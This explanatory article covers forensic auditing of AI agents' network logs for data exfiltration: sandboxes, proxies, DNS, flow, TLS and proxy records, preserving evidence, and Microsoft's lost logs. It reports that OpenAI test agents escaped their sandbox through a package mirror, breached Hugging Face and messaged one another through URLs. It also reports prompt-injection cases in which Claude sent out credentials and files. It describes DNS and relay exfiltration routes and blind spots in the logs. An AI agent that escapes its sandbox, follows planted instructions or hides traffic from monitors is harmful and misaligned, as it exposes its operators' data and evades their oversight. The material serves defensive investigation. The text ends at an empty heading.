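# Auditing an AI agent's network logs after an incident to find out whether data left

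## Agents, sandboxes and the records their traffic leaves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell (a command line) or a web browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and work through files, and these agents often have access to passwords, source code or customer data. If something goes wrong, the company needs to know whether any of that data left its systems. Investigators mainly check network logs, which record the requests that the agent's computer sent out. Most of their methods come from older investigations of human intruders and malicious software. Agents add a further difficulty because they compose new commands as they go, and most of the resulting traffic is legitimate.

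### The agent loop and the transcript

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. These systems run in a short loop, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes in its notes on a 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A program around the model, usually called the harness, prompts the model with a transcript of all actions and observations so far. The harness extracts the next action from the model's reply, executes it, adds the action and its result to the transcript, and prompts the model again.

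The transcript is therefore both the agent's working memory and the first record an investigator asks for. It holds the instructions, the tool calls, the tool outputs and, where the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. It may be incomplete. The harness that METR described shortened long tool outputs and left out the middle of a long transcript when it prompted the model. If an operator stores only the shortened outputs, an investigator can't later read everything a command printed. A transcript also records only the agent's commands and the results it received, which may leave out much of the network activity. For example, a single command that starts a script can open connections to a dozen hosts that don't appear in the transcript.

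### Why agents run in sandboxes, and why sandboxes have exits

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent's code runs with limited access to other systems. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two boundaries, one on the files the agent can read or change and one on the servers it can contact. Each boundary depends on the other, because a compromised agent could send out the keys it finds on the disk if network access were unrestricted, and could escape the sandbox by changing files, then reach the network, if file access were unrestricted.

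Having a person approve each action works badly as an alternative to isolation. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A company can't rely on the model to refuse, either. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it, among routine setup steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. These figures are easier to believe than most vendor statistics because they count against Anthropic's own product. OpenAI also wants its models isolated when it tests their hacking ability, because it runs those tests with some safeguards switched off, according to the technical report on its July 2026 incident.

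A sandbox with no network access would be the safest, and for some tasks it is enough. But many tasks need something from outside, such as web pages for research or packages for software, which are ready-made libraries downloaded from public registries. If the agent loop runs inside the sandbox, it also has to reach the service that hosts the model, or the agent stops. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, warns in its documentation that a policy that allows access only to package registries would cut a coding agent off from its model.

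Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. Operators usually control it with a proxy, a server that forwards the sandbox's requests and can filter and record them, and an allowlist, the list of destinations that the sandbox may contact. Allowlists are often long. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a preset of about seventy domains for common software dependencies, including github.com and google.com. Docker's *Policies* warns that a rule for a domain as broad as github.com allows access to everything on it, including content that any user can post. Codex customers can also restrict the agent to the request types that fetch data (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS). This reduces the ways data can leave but doesn't eliminate them, because a fetch request still carries a web address that the agent composed. OpenAI found agents in training that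 passed messages to one another in such addresses.

According to the Codex documentation, setup scripts run first with full internet access, and the agent then runs with access off by default. A log of the whole task can therefore begin with a burst of traffic that the agent did not initiate. To separate this traffic from the agent's own, the auditor needs to know when the agent took over.

OpenAI's research sandboxes also had limited outbound access. Some had no internet access, while others could use a web cache or a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the public registries for the sandboxes.

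In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI exploited flaws in that package mirror to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16, before the company knew which model had driven it. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that pointed to its own agents. Both companies have since published findings from their logs, so outsiders can compare records from both ends of the traffic.

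### The path of one request

When an agent installs a Python library, its request passes through several points on the way out, and a different party may keep a record at each one.

| Point on the path | What happens | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The model writes the install command and the harness passes it to the sandbox | Transcript | The agent's operator, or the vendor of a hosted agent |
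| Program in the sandbox | The package installer starts and prepares its requests | Process and shell logs, if anything collects them | The sandbox itself, until someone deletes it |
| Name lookup | A resolver translates the registry's domain name into a network address (a DNS query) | DNS query log | Whoever runs the resolver: the operator, a cloud provider or an outside company |
| Connection | Two machines open a connection and exchange packets | Flow record: a summary of the connection without its content | The operator of the network, often through a cloud account |
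| Proxy | The proxy compares the destination with the allowlist, then forwards or refuses the request | Request log | The operator, or the vendor of the sandbox |
| Destination | The registry's server answers | Access log and account records | The owner of the destination |

Sandbox designs differ in when the DNS lookup happens. In Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, programs can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. A program normally gives the proxy a domain name and leaves the lookup to it. The DNS query and the onward connection then carry the proxy's network address. An investigator who has only those two records can't tell which sandbox behind the proxy the traffic came from, and needs the proxy's own log to find out.

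A single tool call usually makes several network requests, so it is normal for one line of the transcript to correspond to a dozen log lines. For example, the Python package installer queries pypi.org for the available versions, downloads the files from files.pythonhosted.org, and repeats both steps for each of the package's dependencies.

The request log is usually the most important of these records for an audit because it sits outside the agent's code and includes requests that never reached their destination. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* (2026), a product page for the company's OpenShell sandbox, describes a fairly typical log, which records the destination, the program that called it, and whether the proxy allowed the connection. The customer keeps the log on its own machines and can retrieve it after the session ends. NVIDIA also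 promises that no connection bypasses logging, but this can be true only of traffic that passes through the proxy, so an auditor should check it.

A sandbox's network log can miss the final destination of its traffic, as happened with OpenAI's package mirror. When a sandbox requests a package from a mirror, its own network traffic shows only a request to an internal server. The mirror then makes a second request to the outside world under its own name. In the July incident, agents turned the mirror into a relay, an intermediate service that forwards requests, so the sandbox's traffic showed the mirror instead of the final destination. Finding that destination required the mirror's records.

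Records inside the sandbox are the weakest evidence, because the agent's code can reach them and they tend to be deleted with the environment. For example, the containers in which Claude runs code for users of claude.ai keep their files for only one session. The destination's records belong to an outside party that may refuse to share them, but nothing in the sandbox can alter them, and they can confirm that a request arrived. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's technical account of an investigation that used both kinds of record. Hugging Face's investigators recovered the agent's actions from the logs of an outside code sandbox that the agent had used, and matched them with logs from Hugging Face's own platform.

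### What counts as exfiltration

OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, adopts NIST's definition of exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". NIST calls the authorized counterpart *information exchange*, which covers accessing or transferring data across a system's authorization boundary to accomplish a mission or business function. The two can look identical in network traffic. A network log seldom records whether a transfer was permitted, so the auditor has to find that in the operator's policies and in the instructions at the start of the transcript.

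A case from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, shows how closely data theft can resemble normal traffic. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved destination that the product needs in order to work, although the account was the wrong one. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since it permits every function the domain offers. It then changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

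A blocked attempt is a request that some control refused. The data in it did not reach its destination, so it is not exfiltration, but it is good evidence of what the agent was trying to do. It is also a reason to keep reading the log, because a later attempt may succeed. On July 6, 2026, after OpenAI had rebuilt its mirror, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it returned errors. About a day and a half later, agents reached a public website.

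Reading data is a separate event from sending it, and a transcript that shows the contents of a secret file proves only access. But the harness puts each observation into the next prompt, so whatever the agent reads normally goes to the service that runs the model. If an outside company hosts that service, the data has left the organization, usually with authorization under a contract. Even when the exchange is authorized, an auditor who overlooks it will give a wrong account of where copies exist.

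It also matters whose system the data left. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. This was exfiltration for Hugging Face, but it appears as a download in the traffic of the machine that fetched them, so a search for large uploads from that machine would miss it.

### The six questions

An audit of this kind has to establish whether data left and, if so, which data, how much, where it went, when, and which agent sent it. The answers come from different records, and an auditor can often find only some of them.

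When TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the contents of a large transfer to an unfamiliar host, flow records can still show the transfer's size and give partial answers about where the data went and when. The address in the log may not be the only destination, because the agent may have used a relay or left the data in a staging location (a place, often a public service, where it stores data or tools between steps). The first alarm is a poor guide to when the activity began. The alerts that led OpenAI to investigate came on July 19, 2026, but the timeline it later assembled begins on April 20, with the first file that an agent is known to have written to the mirror.

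Identifying which agent made a request is harder than identifying which employee did, because many copies of one model may work at once under the same account. OpenAI had given many of its research sandboxes a shared credential for the mirror, so a log entry under that credential could show that an agent had made a request, but not which one.

### Auditing afterwards and watching live

Live monitoring examines traffic or transcripts while the agent runs, and can raise an alarm or cut the connection. An audit after the fact starts when the run is over, and the extra time can lead people to different conclusions from the same evidence. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. Only the later investigation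 identified those events as part of the lead-up to the intrusion.

Investigators auditing logs after an incident also know some of what to look for. An indicator is a concrete trace, such as a hostname, an account or a credential, that they can search for in several logs. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for staging. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account and the mirror's hostname in its own investigation. Someone watching the traffic on July 11 did not have these indicators. OpenAI's statement that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach also calls for caution, because the company was judging a known incident after expanding the monitoring in response to it.

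Auditors can use only the records that were made and kept. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that those records contain, and it limits every conclusion auditors can draw. Their access to the records is also a limit. METR (2026), for example, independently reviewed the agents' transcripts within a date range set by OpenAI, June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts it read were from July 7 or later.

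Anthropic makes a stronger claim for live inspection. It argues that once a poisoned document has led an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorized call and there is no later signal to find. That is true for an auditor who has only the request log, but not as a general rule, because a complete transcript would contain the poisoned text and the destination's records would show whose account received the data.

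An audit can limit the harm from a data leak, though it comes too late to prevent it. A stolen password, for example, works only until its owner changes it, so an investigator who finds one in the outgoing data has reason to warn the owner before finishing the audit.

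## What each kind of network record shows

An investigator may find five kinds of network record: DNS query logs, flow records, TLS connection metadata, proxy logs and full packet captures. Few operators keep all five. Each holds different facts about the same event. Suppose, for example, that at 14:03:07 UTC on March 2, 2026, an agent runs a command that uploads a customer list, `customers.csv`, to a code-hosting site over HTTPS. The file is exactly 2,000,000 bytes (2 MB). The agent's sandbox has the address 10.0.4.17, the site's upload server is `uploads.codehost.example`, and the server accepts the file.

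GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security of the company's agent workflows. It warns that an agent following hidden instructions could upload secrets to the web or encode them in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments.

### DNS query logs

A DNS query log normally holds the time, the address of the machine that asked, the name it asked about and the answer. For the upload, the entry might look like this:

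```
14:03:07.412  client=10.0.4.17  query=uploads.codehost.example  answer=203.0.113.20  ttl=60
```

The last field is the number of seconds for which the machine may reuse the answer. This entry alone shows that something at 10.0.4.17 looked up the upload server. It doesn't show which program made the lookup, whether the sandbox then connected, or how much data the sandbox sent. Timing can help link a lookup to a connection in another log. In a worked example in *conn.log*, part of the manual for the open-source network monitor Zeek, the lookup starts about an eighth of a second before the web request.

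A missing entry in a DNS log is weak evidence that no connection was made. A machine that reuses a cached answer sends no new query, so ten uploads within a minute may produce only one entry. A program that already has the IP address doesn't need a lookup.

A name lookup can also carry data out of the network, even if the proxy denies the request that follows. If a resolver has no stored answer, it passes the query on until a server responsible for that domain replies, and whoever runs that server can read the name, including any data the agent put in it.

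How likely this is depends on the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the log reference for OpenShell, lists denials in which the name resolved to a forbidden address, so in those cases the lookup came before the refusal. Coder's *Agent Firewall*, which documents another product that restricts agents' traffic, describes a dummy DNS server that answers lookups by default. Customers can switch to the real resolver, but Coder warns that this "permits DNS-based data exfiltration". According to *Local policy*, Docker's sandboxes block UDP, which most DNS queries use. A program in the sandbox therefore can't send an ordinary query to an outside resolver, although the proxy on the host still has to look up the sites it contacts.

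DNS logs take little storage, perhaps 100 to 200 bytes per query, but they affect privacy more than their size suggests because they list every service a machine looked up. If employees share the resolver with the agents, the logs also show which sites the employees looked up.

### Flow records

Zeek's flow record of a connection holds the two addresses and ports, the protocol, the start time, the duration, the bytes and packets in each direction, and how the connection ended. With Zeek's field names, the upload might produce this:

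```
14:03:07.498  10.0.4.17:51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443  tcp  duration=2.912
orig_bytes=2004310  resp_bytes=5912  orig_pkts=1402  orig_ip_bytes=2077222  conn_state=SF
```

The originator (`orig`) is the machine that opened the connection, here the sandbox, and the responder (`resp`) is the server. The sandbox sent 2,004,310 bytes, slightly more than the size of the file, because the count includes the request's headers and the overhead of encryption. The larger figure, 2,077,222 bytes, also includes the addressing information on each packet. An auditor needs to know which count a log uses before comparing it with a file's size. The state `SF` means that the connection opened and closed normally, and `S0` means that a connection attempt got no reply.

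This record shows that about 2 MB went to 203.0.113.20 in three seconds and very little came back, which is the pattern of an upload. It contains no file or program name. Zeek calculates the byte counts from the sequence numbers that TCP, the protocol underneath HTTPS, assigns to the data, and according to Zeek's reference, the counts may be inaccurate for large connections.

The IP address doesn't always identify the site, because many sites share the servers of a content-delivery network, a company that delivers web traffic for them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers that had this problem. When a model provider used a content-delivery network, the detector could attribute a connection to that provider only while the computer's DNS cache still held the provider's domain name, which was one to five minutes. An auditor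 who arrives weeks later needs a DNS log or TLS metadata saved at the time of the connection.

Flow records stay small whatever the size of the transfer. Each record in Zeek's example is under 400 characters long, and the record of a 2 GB upload would be about the same length. Flow records also expose less information than the other kinds of record, although they do show who contacted whom and when.

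### TLS connection metadata

At the start of an HTTPS connection, the client sends an unencrypted greeting that normally includes the name of the site it wants. A monitor on the network can record that name, the versions and ciphers that the client offers, and a fingerprint calculated from those offers, which can help to distinguish one program from another. For the upload:

```
14:03:07.521  10.0.4.17:51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443
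server_name=uploads.codehost.example  version=TLSv1.3  client_fingerprint=7c1e...
```

The server name usually identifies the destination even when several sites share an address. Google Cloud's *URL filtering logs* contain a similar record. Each entry covers one connection that a firewall allowed or denied based on the domain and server name, and it lists the source and destination addresses and ports. The product's name is slightly misleading, because filtering by server name ignores the path, which is the part of a URL after the domain.

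An investigator with only this entry can conclude that a program at 10.0.4.17 requested an encrypted session with the upload server. The entry contains no byte counts, so it would look almost the same if the program had fetched a small text file from that server. The client also supplies the server name, which may not match the real destination, and a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello can hide it. The current version of TLS encrypts the server's certificate, so a passive monitor can't use it to check the name. The sizes and timing of encrypted packets support some statistical inferences about what the agent was doing, but those inferences require more data than this entry contains.

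This record takes a few hundred bytes per connection to store. Its privacy risk is similar to that of DNS logs, except that each name in it belongs to a connection that a machine actually started.

### Proxy logs, without and with decryption

When a program sends an HTTPS request through a proxy, it normally asks the proxy to open a tunnel to the destination with a request of the type CONNECT. The proxy then passes encrypted bytes in both directions and can't read them. In the default format of Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, the upload would produce one line:

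```
1772460190.410  2912  10.0.4.17  TCP_TUNNEL/200  5912  CONNECT  uploads.codehost.example:443  ...
```

An investigator could easily misread the time and the size in this line. The time at the start corresponds to 14:03:10, three seconds after the upload began, because Squid normally writes an entry when the transaction ends. Subtracting the duration in the second column (2,912 milliseconds) gives the start time. The 5,912 is the number of bytes delivered to the client, and the line doesn't include the 2 MB that went out. A search of this log for large transfers would therefore find downloads but miss the upload. Operators can add a column for outbound bytes, so an auditor should check the log format before drawing conclusions from sizes.

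By itself, the line is evidence that the proxy opened a tunnel to the upload server for 10.0.4.17 and that the tunnel stayed open for about three seconds. One tunnel can carry many requests, so the line may represent more than one.

A proxy that decrypts traffic presents its own certificate to the sandbox, which has to be set up to trust it. The proxy reads each request, encrypts it again and sends it on. Its log can then describe the request itself:

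```
14:03:10.410  10.0.4.17  POST  uploads.codehost.example/kestrel/notes/files?name=customers.csv
status=201  request_bytes=2000412  response_bytes=873
```

This entry is the most informative so far because it shows a 2 MB submission to a particular project, `kestrel/notes`, and a reply indicating that the server had created something. The project name matters because an allowed site can hold both the company's account and an attacker's, as in the Claude Cowork case. But the agent chose the file name `customers.csv`, so the name doesn't establish what the file contained.

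Even with decryption, the log may lack the part of the URL that an investigator most wants, the query terms after the question mark. According to IPFire, an open-source firewall that includes Squid, the proxy leaves these out of its log by default to protect privacy. The log would then omit the file name in the example and any data that an agent had put in the query terms of a fetch request.

A proxy log entry takes up a few hundred bytes whether or not the proxy decrypts traffic, but decryption greatly increases the privacy risk. A decrypting proxy can read passwords, customer data and private messages, and a log with full URLs may contain working access tokens. Few logs store request bodies, partly for this reason. Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate, so operators exempt them from decryption, which leaves gaps in the log.

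### Full packet capture

A packet capture is a copy of everything that crossed a point on the network. In an example from Zeek's manual, a flow record shows that a machine sent 77 bytes to a web server. Decoding the packet capture also shows that those bytes were a request for the front page of testmyids.com, and that the program identified itself as version 7.47.0 of curl, a common command-line tool.

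That request used plain HTTP. The invented upload used HTTPS, so a capture would hold the readable greeting with the server name, followed by some 1,400 outbound packets like this one:

```
14:03:08.117342  10.0.4.17:51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443  payload=1448  (encrypted)
```

An investigator can establish the exact timing and size of the transfer and the server name the client requested from the capture alone, but can't recover the customer list. Modern TLS creates new keys for each session, so even the server's private key won't decrypt a stored capture. To read the customer list, the investigator would need the operator to have saved the session keys at the time, or to have captured the traffic where a proxy had already decrypted it.

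A capture can also be incomplete. Elastic's *Zeek fields*, a list of the Zeek network monitor's log fields, includes capture loss, which is the percentage of captured acknowledgements that refer to data missing from the capture. A high percentage means that some of the traffic is missing.

Packet captures take much more storage than the other records. The 2 MB upload takes more than 2 MB in a capture, over 5,000 times as much as its flow record, and a link running constantly at one gigabit per second would fill about 11 terabytes a day. A capture of unencrypted traffic also contains every secret that crossed the network. Many operators therefore capture only selected traffic, or start capturing after an alarm, when the data may already have left.

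### Reading methods, status codes and byte counts

Every HTTP request has a method, which is the operation the client asks for. GET fetches something, HEAD fetches only the headers that describe it, POST submits data, PUT stores data at a given address, and PATCH changes part of the existing data. The method alone doesn't show which way data went, although POST and PUT are the obvious ones to check for uploads. A GET request can carry data out in its URL or headers, and many services use POST for searches. Git, the tool programmers use to share code, uses POST for both downloads and uploads over HTTPS. A download request goes to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` and an upload goes to one ending in `git-receive-pack`, because the paths are named from the server's point of view.

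The auditor has to establish whether a status code came from the destination or from a proxy. A 403 from the destination means it received the request and refused it. OpenShell's proxy also returns 403 when it denies a tunnel, but then nothing reached the destination. It returns 502 when it allowed the connection but couldn't reach the server. The 200 in the Squid line above also came from the proxy, and means only that the tunnel opened.

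When the code does come from the destination, a status code in the 200s shows that the server accepted the request, and 201 shows that it created something. Neither shows what the request contained. Codes in the 400s and 500s indicate a refusal or a failure, but they don't prove that the data stayed inside, because the server may have received the whole file before responding. For an upload that ended in an error, the outbound byte count is usually better evidence than the code.

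A denial can keep data in only if it comes before the data is sent. AWS's *Logging and Monitoring*, the documentation for Amazon's network firewall, lists three points at which a proxy rule can act: before the DNS lookup, before the request and after the response. If a rule blocked the traffic only after the response, the request had already gone out, along with any data in it.

Counts of bytes sent and received are most useful together, because their ratio helps distinguish an upload from a download. The invented upload sent about 340 bytes for every byte it received, whereas a download would receive far more than it sent. The meaning of "sent" and "received" depends on which machine the log describes, so it helps to find a known transfer, such as a package download, and check which column holds the larger number. A connection that stayed open for an hour may include both uploads and downloads,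 and a much larger download can then obscure a 2 MB upload in the totals.

### What current agent sandboxes record

Agent sandboxes vary in what they log, so the invented upload would leave quite different traces in four products with public documentation.

| Product | Unit of the log | URL and method | Calling program | Transfer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Connection, plus each HTTP request it inspects | For inspected requests | Yes, with process number | Absent from the sample connection records |
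| Coder Agent Firewall | HTTP request | Yes, full URL | No | No |
| Docker Sandboxes | Host, with a count of requests | No | No | No |
| GitHub Agentic Workflow Firewall | HTTP or HTTPS request or tunnel | Full HTTPS URL only with decryption | Not a standard Squid field | Depends on the Squid format |

None of these formats has a field for the body of a request, so none would contain the customer list.

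OpenShell records which program made a connection, which few network logs can do. In the invented case, it would record that `/usr/bin/curl` connected to the upload server on port 443, along with the process number and the rule that allowed the connection. If the proxy inspected the request, a second line would give the POST and its URL. A sample record in NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, for a denied connection to github.com, also includes the program's full command line, which in the invented case could include the file's name. The same record lists github.com's address as 198.18.0.2, which is in a range reserved for network tests. The address is presumably a placeholder supplied inside the sandbox, so an investigator would not find it in other logs.

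In NVIDIA's sample OpenShell connection record, the word "Success" accompanies a message that the proxy allowed the connection, so it isn't the website's reply. OpenShell can also run filters that change outgoing requests, and the log records whether they did. If a filter changed a request, the data that left differs from the file in the sandbox.

How much OpenShell inspects depends on its rules. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a preset for personal use that allows connections to any host on the two standard web ports, as long as the host's address is in a permitted range. The preset doesn't inspect the protocol or the content, so under a rule like that the agent may have sent a POST request even if the log has no POST line. Log lines can also be lost, because the software drops new ones when its queue is full. NVIDIA promises complete logging on the product page, but its technical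 documentation describes log collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history".

For the upload, Coder's audit log would record the decision to allow it, the request method (POST), the full URL, the time, the rule that allowed it, and the workspace and its owner. It wouldn't record the server's reply. In Coder's own example, the log marks a request as "allow" even though the server answered with a 500 error. Coder also writes a separate local log, which its sample configuration limits to warnings, meaning blocked requests. With that setting, an auditor who found only the local log would see no record of a successful upload.

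Docker's log is the least detailed of the four. *Monitoring policies* shows one line for each combination of sandbox and host, with the matching rule, the time of the last request and the number of requests. In its example, 42 requests to Anthropic's API share one line. The upload would raise the count for the code-hosting site by one, and a later request to that site would overwrite its time. The log shows that a sandbox contacted a site, but not when it first did so or what it sent.

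GitHub's firewall for agent workflows uses the Squid proxy. According to GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, Squid logs all HTTP and HTTPS traffic and whether it was allowed or denied, while the Linux kernel log covers other protocols and blocked traffic. GitHub's *CLI Reference* states that full URLs are visible only if the operator turns on decryption. Without decryption, an upload to a code-hosting site would probably appear as an allowed tunnel to that site.

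Coding agents can also produce their own logs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results together with the proxy's decisions, which puts the command and the network event in the same log. But the proxy is optional. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* notes that commands have unrestricted direct access to the internet when network access is on and the proxy is off, in which case there would be no proxy decisions to export. For Claude Code, Anthropic's documentation in October 2025 said that an organisation could use a custom proxy to decrypt HTTPS traffic and log all requests. An auditor shouldn't assume that either log exists by default.

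### The six questions and the five records

The table shows what an investigator can learn from each record alone. Combining records often helps more than improving any one of them. For example, a flow record and a TLS entry for the same connection together show the site, the time and the amount of data transferred, without decryption.

| Question | DNS query log | Flow record | TLS metadata | Proxy log | Packet capture |
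|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did data leave? | Only whatever the looked-up name contained | Strong evidence, if many bytes went out and the server replied | Only that a client began an encrypted session | Without decryption, that a tunnel opened; with it, that a server accepted a request | Strong evidence, from the packets themselves |
| Which data? | No, apart from the name | No | No | With decryption, the URL and perhaps a file name; seldom the body | Only if the traffic was unencrypted or the session keys survive |
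| How much? | No | Yes, approximately | No | Only if the format counts outbound bytes | Yes, if the capture is complete |
| Where did it go? | The name and address, if a connection followed | The address, which several sites may share | The server name that the client requested | The host; with decryption, often the project or account | The address and usually the server name |
| When? | Time of the lookup | Start and duration | Start of the session | Often the end of the request | Time of every packet |
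| Which agent sent it? | The address that asked | The sending address | The sending address and a hint about the program | The sandbox or program, if the product records it | The sending address |

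## Preserving the records and tying each request to an agent

Some records of an agent's traffic are already disappearing when an investigator arrives. Sandboxes shut down, caches expire, and new entries overwrite the oldest ones in full log files. Responders can also destroy evidence by rebuilding the affected machines to restore service. The investigator therefore has to secure the records before reading most of them. The next step is to work out which agent made each request, which often depends on identifiers the operator chose long before the incident.

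### The order of preservation

NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* advises investigators to plan the order of collection by weighing each source's likely value, its volatility (how easily it disappears) and the effort needed to get it. The guide is older than the containers in which most agents now run, but the same factors apply. For an agent incident, they mean stopping deletion first, then copying the records that would disappear soonest, recording hashes of the copies, and only then rebuilding.

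Log systems delete entries after a set number of days, sandbox platforms remove containers when a run ends, and package mirrors clear old files from their caches. The investigator has to get each system's owner to suspend these deletions. The investigator also has to ask outside parties, such as the vendor of a hosted sandbox or the site that received the data, to do the same on the first day, even if they take weeks to answer. According to NIST, getting copies of an internet provider's records typically requires a court order, and the provider may keep deleting old entries in the meantime.

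Stopping the agent can also delete evidence. Stopping a container ends its programs and loses their memory, whereas pausing it freezes the programs and keeps the memory. Removing the container deletes the files the agent wrote there, and some platforms do this automatically when a container stops. It is usually safest to cut the container's network access, so that no more data can leave, and then pause it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests that organizations consider tools that automatically halt an infected container. Halting it limits the harm, but if the container is deleted when it stops, the tool has to copy the memory and files first.

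Leaving the agent online to watch what it does delays containment. NIST's 2025 recommendations warn that this kind of delay can be dangerous, because an attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems, and advise discussing it with the legal department first.

Once deletion has stopped, the investigator copies the most fragile records first. The table lists them in roughly that order.

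| Record | What destroys it | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the running sandbox | Stopping the container or restarting the machine | Running programs, open connections and perhaps the session keys for decrypting a packet capture |
| DNS cache | Expiry, often within minutes | The name behind a network address |
| Files in the sandbox | Removal of the container | Scripts the agent wrote and files it prepared for upload |
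| Cache of a proxy or package mirror | Routine clearing or a rebuild | Content that passed through a relay |
| Log files on a single machine | Newer entries | Details that the central log omits |
| Central request logs and transcripts | The end of the retention period | The longest continuous record |
| Records of outside parties | The other party's retention period | Whether the data arrived, and in whose account |

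The central request log is often the most valuable record, but it comes late in this order because collecting it can wait once someone has suspended its deletion. The memory of a running sandbox will probably be gone by the next day. An investigator who starts with the log because it is easy to export may lose the only copy of the script that made the upload.

Investigators should also copy records from sandboxes that raised no alarm. NIST warns that responders who check only the known targets, or check the others superficially, may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere. Other runs of the same model, or runs that used the same credential, are the obvious places to look. Turning on more detailed logging can help record continuing activity, but it may alter evidence and alert the attacker, so investigators should note when they did it.

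A cryptographic hash, which NIST's forensics guide calls a message digest, is a short value calculated from the whole content of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash. The investigator calculates the hashes of the original and the copy, checks that they match, and stores the result separately from the copy. The hashes won't match if the log is still growing, so the investigator has to close the file or copy a fixed range of entries. All further work uses the copy. A hash calculated a week late can reveal only changes made after that week.

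The forensics guide also describes a chain of custody, which records everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. NIST's 2025 recommendations accept that organizations might not follow formal custody procedures in every incident, but still treat the collected data as evidence. The 2006 guide recommends preserving evidence by default if its importance is unclear. This creates a privacy risk, because copied logs and memory can contain working passwords and personal data unrelated to the incident. The copies therefore need tighter access controls than the originals often had.

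Rebuilding comes last because it erases whatever nobody has copied. But keeping a critical system offline for hours can cost a company a lot of money, so the usual compromise is to take the affected machine offline, copy its storage, and put a clean replacement into service while the investigation continues. OpenAI did this with its compromised package mirror. On July 5, 2026, it took the mirror offline, preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt mirror was online early the next day, UTC. If OpenAI hadn't preserved the storage, the rebuild would probably have destroyed the files that agents had left on the old mirror.

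### What expired logs cost Microsoft

Preservation can't recover logs that expired before anyone noticed the incident. Microsoft lost logs this way in a case that involved human hackers instead of agents. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email hosted by the company. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine, and used it to forge tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government panel's report, states that the group compromised mailboxes at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

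Microsoft then had to work out how the key had left its systems. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on September 6, 2023, a system that signed logins crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory. Microsoft said that a software fault allowed the key to remain in the snapshot and that the company moved the snapshot to a network connected to the internet. Storm-0558 later compromised the account of an engineer who had access to it there. Because of its log retention policies, Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, but it called this route "the most probable mechanism".

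On March 12, 2024, Microsoft corrected the post to say it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The software fault had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, but not whether the key was in it. Microsoft still considered it most likely that the key had left through operational errors and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft had told the Board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

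Microsoft couldn't prove the route because the logs had expired. But that doesn't explain why it reported that a crash dump held the key, since it didn't need network logs to check whether it had such a dump. A more careful report would have said that no logs covered the period and listed the routes that remained possible. NIST's forensics guide gives similar advice for any event with more than one plausible explanation.

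The suspected theft dated from 2021 and the discovery from June 2023, so logs of the theft would have had to be kept for about two years. Limited retention also made it uncertain when the email intrusion began. Microsoft had published a start date of May 15, 2023, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. The State Department reported the intrusion on June 16, and 30 days of logs would have reached back only to about May 17. If the first known event falls near the start of the surviving logs, an auditor should report that the activity began no later than the date of that event.

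The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a license that included a detailed log of mailbox access. A later test by the US cybersecurity agency indicated that the group couldn't have avoided creating entries in that log. British victims didn't have this log, which made it harder for the UK's cybersecurity agency to check Microsoft's claims of earlier activity. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logs by default, at no extra charge.

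### Tying a request to a run

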